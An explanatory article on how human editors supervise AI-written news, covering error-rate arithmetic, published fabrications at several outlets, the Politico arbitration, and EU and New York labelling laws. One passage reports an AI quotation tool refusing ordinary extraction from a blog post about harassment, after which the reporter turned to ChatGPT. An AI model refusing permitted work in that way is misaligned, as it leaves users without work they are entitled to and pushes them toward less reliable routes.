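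The number of errors that reach readers depends on the share of drafts that contain an error, e, and the share of those errors that the editor catches, c.

share of published items with an error = e × (1 − c)

The table shows how many of 1,000 published items would contain an error.

| Drafts with an error | Editor catches 90% | Editor catches 70% | Editor catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 60 | 140 |
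| 5% | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 1% | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The number of errors a newsroom publishes depends on how often the model makes mistakes and how often the editor catches them, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in the other. But the two rates may not be independent. An editor who finds a mistake in every fifth draft has a reason to read closely. If the newsroom buys a better model and only one draft in 20 contains a mistake, she may start to skim. If her catch rate fell from 90% to 30%, published errors would rise from 20 to 35 per 1,000 drafts, even though the new model makes a quarter as many mistakes.

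### Errors that don't look like errors

An editor can read a false statement in a draft without recognising that it's false. An invented quotation, for example, looks just like a real one.

Omissions are hard to notice for an editor who reads only the draft, because the missing fact isn't there to check. Suppose 100 drafts are flawed, half with a false statement and half missing a fact that readers need. An editor who reads only the drafts might catch 90% of the false statements and 10% of the omissions, which would leave five false statements and 45 omissions. If the newsroom then hired a perfect fact-checker to catch the remaining false statements, it would still publish the 45 omissions. To find them, somebody has to read the source material as well, which is much of the work that AI was supposed to save.

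### Whether editors keep looking

Psychologists have found that people searching for targets, such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. There is much less evidence about journalists.

In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two professional journalists used AI to help turn news articles into short videos, and an editor assessed the results. The videos contained six major and eight minor errors. AI introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, and the journalists did not catch them before filming. One script included the line "How about I come and start training my own railings?" When the editor asked whether this was something the journalist knew about, perhaps a local phrase, the journalist answered, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

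Two people are far too few to give a general rate. The figures also leave out the errors that the journalists caught, so the share they missed can't be calculated. Most of the examples were faults of craft, such as empty dialogue or too few facts, rather than false claims. Still, the journalist's answer describes assuming that the machine had a reason for something odd, a habit that would be dangerous with facts too.

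Some of the cases on Tobitt's list involve errors that any attentive reader would notice. In May 2026, a Telegraph article about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping included a paragraph, apparently from a chatbot, offering "two additional subheads" to maintain an "authoritative, broadsheet pace". Two months later, a Facebook post from the local news site Bristol Live ended with an offer to write alternative headlines.

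From November 2022, the personal finance team at the technology site CNET published 77 short explainers that an AI tool had drafted. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After an error became public, the team audited all 77 explainers and issued corrections on 41, or 53%. The editor-in-chief said that only a small number needed substantial correction, and that the other faults included incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language.

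That tool is four years old, so the 53% is weak evidence of what today's models get wrong. It is better evidence about review, because the team whose audit found the errors had also edited the stories. The editors evidently could spot such errors when they had a reason to look and enough time. Some of the errors may have been their own, since they had added text to the drafts.

A newsroom could measure how often its editors catch errors by planting some in a few drafts and counting how many they find, as long as someone removes the rest before publication. This might also keep editors more alert, because they would come across mistakes more often.

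### When checking costs as much as writing

Suppose a reporter needs an hour to write a summary containing 20 statements of fact, and a model can produce one almost instantly. If checking each statement against its source takes two minutes, the full check takes 40 minutes and the newsroom saves 20 minutes. If each check takes three minutes, the newsroom saves no time.

An editor near a deadline can save 40 minutes instead of 20 by checking only half the statements, but she then can't expect to catch more than about half of the false ones. A newsroom that reports large time savings from AI may therefore be checking less thoroughly than it thinks.

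Reporters' drafts and AI drafts both need checking, but a reporter who has read the documents and called the sources can tell the editor which figures she is unsure about. With an AI draft, the editor has to treat every sentence as equally doubtful. In the European broadcasters' tests, journalists sometimes needed hours to check a single answer from an AI assistant.

Attard and colleagues conclude that Australian newsrooms use AI less than others partly because they see too little benefit for the resources it takes. That may be a sensible calculation and not just caution. Whether the benefit justifies the resources depends heavily on the task, because some checks take very little effort. An editor can confirm a quotation just by searching the source for the exact words.

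### Three failures and the missing checks

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a supplement whose summer reading list included books that do not exist. A freelance writer had used an AI agent to make the list. He worked for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made pages to newspapers and had a strict policy against using AI to create content. The Sun-Times said the supplement went into the paper "without review from our editorial team", and without a label to show that another company had produced it.

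Searching for each title in a library catalogue would have exposed the list in minutes. The writer didn't do it, and nobody at the Sun-Times was responsible for checking. King Features' ban on AI may even have made a check seem unnecessary, since an editor who believes a supplier never uses AI has no reason to look for the mistakes AI typically makes. The Sun-Times has since required bought-in material to meet its own editorial standards.

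The technology site Ars Technica had a written policy on AI and years of experience covering AI's faults. In February 2026, it retracted an article that attributed invented quotations to Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called this "a serious failure of our standards". OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) reports that the site later fired Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter, who had written the article with a colleague.

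Edwards was using AI to collect quotations, not to write the story. In a statement that Tobitt quotes, he explained that he was working while ill and tried an experimental tool that was supposed to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. He then used the paraphrase as a quotation, and neither he, his co-author, nor anyone else at the site checked it against the blog before publication.

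Ars Technica's new rules ban some uses of AI rather than adding another check. Journalists may not use it to generate, extract or summarise anything that they then attribute to a named source. They lose a useful function, but the ban removes the step where a paraphrase can turn into a quotation unnoticed.

Two months after the retraction, The New York Times made a very similar mistake. It quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as telling "turncoats" who had changed party to resign their seats that night. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. In the speech that the newspaper now quotes, Poilievre instead proposed that voters should be able to petition to remove such politicians. The newspaper corrected the article more than two weeks after publication. Its editors wrote in a note that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

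At both publications, somebody could have found the error by searching the original text. A short program could do this for every quotation in an article, if reporters had to file their sources with their drafts. It would check every quotation the same way even if it rarely found an error, whereas an editor would get tired. It couldn't detect that a real quotation was a joke or had been taken out of context, so an editor would still need to read the source.

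Review can also improve a bad article without revealing what is wrong with it. In September 2026, the magazine Science removed a story after learning that its author had impersonated the British journalist Caroline Williams and apparently used AI. The real Williams saw the original draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written", but said several rounds of editing had made it publishable. The editors had communicated with the author only by email.

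None of this shows how often human review fails. Tobitt collects cases that went wrong and somebody noticed, so her list doesn't include drafts that editors fixed or errors that nobody has found.

### Where supervision has worked

Figures on successful use are harder to find, but according to Attard and colleagues, the BBC's fact-checking unit, BBC Verify, has a tool that detects deepfake photographs with 90% accuracy, and people check its results.

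A tool with that accuracy would be unreliable on its own. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs are fake and that the tool is right about 90% of the fakes and 90% of the real ones. It would correctly flag 45 fakes and wrongly flag 95 real photographs, so only about a third of the flagged photographs would be fake. But a journalist who examines the 140 flagged photographs can clear the real ones and has 860 fewer to look at, though five of those 860 would be fakes the tool missed.

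This arrangement avoids much of the trouble with AI drafts because the journalist can see which pictures are flagged, whereas nothing in a fluent draft shows her which sentences are weak. She also finds that one in three flagged pictures is fake, so she has less reason to stop paying attention.

The New York Times used AI in a similar way to study words that were disappearing from American government websites. It extracted text from about 5,000 snapshots of pages taken before and after Donald Trump returned to office, and explained its method alongside the results. A reporter can confirm that a word disappeared by opening the two versions of a page, which is much faster than reading all 5,000 snapshots.

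Two crisis experts who checked emergency messages written by GPT-4o-mini changed only 4.3% of them, one of the lower correction rates for AI-written text. However, the experts were taking part in a study, and an official who approves such messages every day may not stay as careful when wrong advice is so rare.

### Who answers for an article

In 2026, the website of The Plain Dealer in Cleveland published a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, one of the newspaper's reporters, while she was on her honeymoon. She said she had not written or reviewed it. The website called this an error and replaced her name with that of a desk that uses AI tools and has staff review the results. If the story had defamed somebody, they might have complained to a reporter who had never seen it.

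Many journalists think that editorial judgement requires a person who can be questioned, corrected and sued. Questioning that person can show a newsroom what to change. Edwards could explain how a paraphrase got into his notes, so Ars Technica knew which practice to ban. A chatbot's account of its own mistake would be a weaker guide. The threat of a lawsuit or dismissal also gives people a reason to check before they publish.

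Having somebody to blame also matters to people who have been wronged. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used chatbots to summarise reports for his blog about journalism. A freelance journalist could not verify quotations in 15 of the blog's 53 posts. Vandermeersch said that he had fallen "into the trap of hallucinations". In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people he misquoted replied that blaming a chatbot provides little accountability. Mediahuis was at least able to suspend Vandermeersch from his role as a fellow.

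But the same case weakens the argument. Vandermeersch was experienced, used his own name and had a reputation to lose, but still published the quotations. He had discovered late in 2025 that two of his articles contained invented quotations and didn't correct them at the time.

The opposing view is that readers need accurate news and do not care who or what produced it. Being able to find out the editor's name does not protect a parent who gets wrong advice about a chlorine leak. If an unsupervised system made errors in 1% of its weather reports and a supervised one in 3%, requiring supervision would lead to more wrong forecasts. Attard and colleagues describe a related argument from the media director of SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster. She thinks that requiring a person in every interaction with AI stops newsrooms from using its advantages and does little about its known problems.

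This is persuasive for tasks in which someone can count the errors, such as reporting yesterday's rainfall. It is less persuasive for deciding which story should lead a site, where there are no errors to count and someone needs the authority to change the choice. Even the rainfall system needs a person to decide what error rate is acceptable and switch it off if it exceeds that rate.

A publisher can take responsibility for an article that none of its employees has read. The Sun-Times apologised after readers complained to it about a reading list that its journalists had not reviewed. The need for somebody to take responsibility therefore does not by itself show that a person must check every item. A newspaper could accept full legal liability for unreviewed AI text if the text's measured error rate were low enough, much as a manufacturer is liable for products that it inspects only by sample.

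Newspapers disagree about whether columnists may use AI if they take responsibility for the result. In August 2026, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI for a column in The Wall Street Journal. "My name is on the piece. It's my message," he said, and the newspaper's opinion editor defended the column as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. That same month, the Financial Times put a notice on a Harvard professor's column because he had used AI to condense it, which the newspaper's rules prohibit. The Journal's position is easier to defend for opinion than for reporting, because Druckenmiller is the best authority on what he thinks about bond buybacks and can check the text against his own views. Edwards was reporting someone else's views, so he needed Shambaugh's blog to check them.

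### A ruling against Politico

At the political news company Politico, the dispute went to an arbitrator. The union had won a contract in 2024 that required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' jobs. The contract also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight.

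Politico's union complained about two AI products. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate prominently on the homepage, without human editing. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*, one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars. Report Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. These reports cited Politico's journalists, but no editor reviewed them.

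Roush (2025) reported in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* that management argued these experimental tools were not subject to its normal editorial standards. According to MediaPost, the deputy editor-in-chief said he would not publish a Report Builder text as an article "because it's not an article". On this view, the company could sell text based on its journalists' work with no editor responsible for it. Subscribers had little reason to expect this when they saw Politico's name on a report.

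On 26 November 2025, the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by using both products. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) quotes his view that AI wins if the goal is speed at the expense of accuracy and accountability. If accuracy and accountability are the minimum, he wrote, AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work. After months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

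These accounts of the ruling come from the union that won. The decision interprets one company's contract, so it doesn't bind other newsrooms, though other unions can cite it. Its statements about accuracy apply to tools from 2024 and early 2025 and will become less relevant as models improve, but the contract would still require the company to give notice, bargain and provide oversight even for a tool that made no mistakes.

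### What the European Union exempts

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated it. The exemption that matters most to newsrooms, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, applies if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and "a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.

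Text can go unlabelled only if both conditions hold. A publisher that accepts responsibility for unreviewed text must still label it, and so must someone who reviews text for which nobody takes responsibility. The responsible party can be a company rather than an individual editor, because a "legal person" can be a company.

The European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on these duties on 20 July. According to another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, they require substantive review rather than a cursory check, and the exemption no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after an editor has approved it. If an editor approves a story about the chlorine leak and an AI tool then rewrites it as a notification, the publisher would probably have to label the notification unless somebody reviews the new version. A second review might also have caught Apple's false alerts, although Apple,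 not the publishers, had shortened the text.

The exemption from labelling depends on whether an editor has properly reviewed the AI-written article, regardless of whether the article is accurate. EU law thus gives weight to human review for its own sake. But regulators may struggle to tell substantive review from a quick glance, since the published text can look the same after either.

### New York's unsigned bill

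New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, as The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reported. The act would require a conspicuous label at the top of news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created", or a spoken one at the start of audio. The state attorney general could seek fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, as well as a court order to stop publication.

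Earlier versions of the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) included a section on oversight of AI systems that is missing from the final text. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) confirms that legislators dropped mandatory human oversight, along with protections for jobs and sources, and kept only the labelling.

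The New York bill exempts only content that is eligible for copyright. American copyright depends on human authorship, so a person would have to have contributed enough to the writing, whereas the EU exemption depends on whether a person reviewed it. If AI wrote a council report and an editor checked every line without changing it, EU law would not require the publisher to label it, but the New York bill probably would.

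Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild union, supports the bill because newsrooms can currently ignore or change their own AI guidelines. Publishers and authors have rarely disclosed AI use voluntarily. In the sample of flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked, 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI.

Critics object that the word "substantially" is vague. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that it doesn't make clear whether a journalist could use AI for research or to polish grammar. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) adds that the exemption would force editors to answer an unsettled copyright question for every article. The think tank expects small newsrooms to label everything or stop using AI, because they can't afford the legal advice.

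Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act, and she appears not to have decided by early December. On 20 November she vetoed another bill that had also passed almost unanimously, which would have made AI platforms warn users that the platforms' answers may be inaccurate. She objected that it would also have covered artistic work and might have violated free-speech protections, Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. The FAIR News Act applies only to news media, so it would affect less artistic work. But Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which opposes the act, points out that the American constitution protects editorial decisions more strongly than commercial speech.
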